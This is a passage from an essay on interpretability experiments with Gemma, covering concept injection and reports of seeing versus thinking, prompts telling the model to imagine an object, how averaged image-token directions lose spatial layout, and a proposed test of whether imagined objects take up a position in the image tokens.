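Imagery is weaker than sight, so it usually stays below the threshold for seeming real. A strong enough mental image should therefore seem real, and a faint picture should be easier to accept as real when it matches what a person is imagining.

Gemma's shift from 0 to 51 per cent broadly fits this account. So does its behaviour when the injected concept matched the picture. It nearly always reported seeing the object and rarely mentioned a thought as well, as if the two signals had merged.

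The prompt's wording matters as well as the injection's strength. When the researchers removed the sentence saying that an injected thought is separate from the image, reports of seeing the concept rose from 23 to 65 per cent at the same strength. Asking about the injection before asking what the model saw eliminated correct thought reports. A threshold model could explain this only if the wording moved the threshold. People's thresholds may well shift with their expectations too, but a simpler explanation for a model filling in a form is that it puts a highly active word in whichever field the wording makes suitable. The "first word" control counts against the crudest version of this explanation at a strength of 0.2, but the researchers report no such control at 0.4, where false reports of seeing were most common.

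Another difference is that Perky's participants produced the signal themselves by trying to imagine something, whereas Gemma received a vector from outside. The injection experiments test how a model attributes content to a source, without requiring it to generate an image.

### Told to imagine

A smaller experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tests something closer to imagery. The researchers gave Gemma a picture of an object, Y, and had it write the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a Y". In one condition they also told it to imagine a second object, X, and in another they told it not to think about X. They then measured how closely the activations at the sentence's tokens aligned with the direction for X.

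For 85 to 93 per cent of the concepts, Gemma's activations between layers 37 and 53 matched the direction derived from pictures of X more closely when it was told to imagine X than when it was told not to think about X. For an unrelated concept, the proportion ranged from 35 to 59 per cent across the comparisons. Both prompts mentioned X, so the mention alone doesn't explain the difference, and the instruction clearly affected the activations. But the percentages don't show how large the shift was, and part of the difference might come from suppression when Gemma was told not to think about X.

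The overlap between imagining X and seeing X could reflect a shift towards a general concept, such as "orange", which would raise the match with both picture-derived and text-derived directions. Researchers have concluded from similar overlaps in the human brain that imagining something partly recreates the state of seeing it. In the model, though, the overlap appeared in layers where picture and text directions had already begun to converge, and the match with text-derived directions was even more consistent, at 95 to 99 per cent of concepts.

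The picture directions also contain almost no layout. To make one, the researchers averaged the activations over all 256 image tokens. Take a row of four tokens and a single number that records how strongly each one represents "orange":

```
                     tokens        average
orange on the left   1  0  0  0     0.25
orange on the right  0  0  0  1     0.25
```

The averages are identical. In a real model they might differ slightly, because an orange's token may also carry information about its position. But every picture used to make the directions showed one object in the centre, and the researchers subtracted the average over all the pictures, which removed whatever the pictures had in common, including the central position. The overlap can therefore show that imagining and seeing share content, but it couldn't show that they share a picture, even if they did.

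### An orange on the left

The missing experiment would vary where the model imagines the object. Researchers should put the instruction "Imagine an orange on the left" before a plain grey picture, because an instruction that follows the picture cannot change the picture's tokens.

They would first use real pictures to find the direction that an orange adds to the tokens it covers at each position, then look for those directions in the grey picture's tokens. If the model uses its image tokens as something like Kosslyn's visual buffer, "orange" should become more active in the left-hand tokens than in the right-hand ones, and the reverse should happen when the instruction specifies the right. If the model keeps only propositions, the image tokens might not change at all, or "orange" might become equally active everywhere, with the position recorded at the words of the instruction.

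One necessary control is the sentence "Do not imagine an orange on the left". It names the same object and place as the instruction to imagine one, so it would help separate imagining from reading. Some trials should use places without simple names, such as a third of the way across and just below the middle. The model should also have an image encoder that keeps features on the right patches, or a real layout could go undetected.

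A null result in the image tokens would not rule out a layout in later tokens. Researchers could use spatial IDs to examine those tokens. They could ask Gemma to imagine the orange on the left, then check whether the activation at a later mention of "orange" contains the ID that a pictured orange on the left would have. A match would show that imagining and seeing share a coordinate, which both views allow. To show that they share a layout, researchers would have to remove the codes for one region, as in the test with the cup that straddles a boundary.
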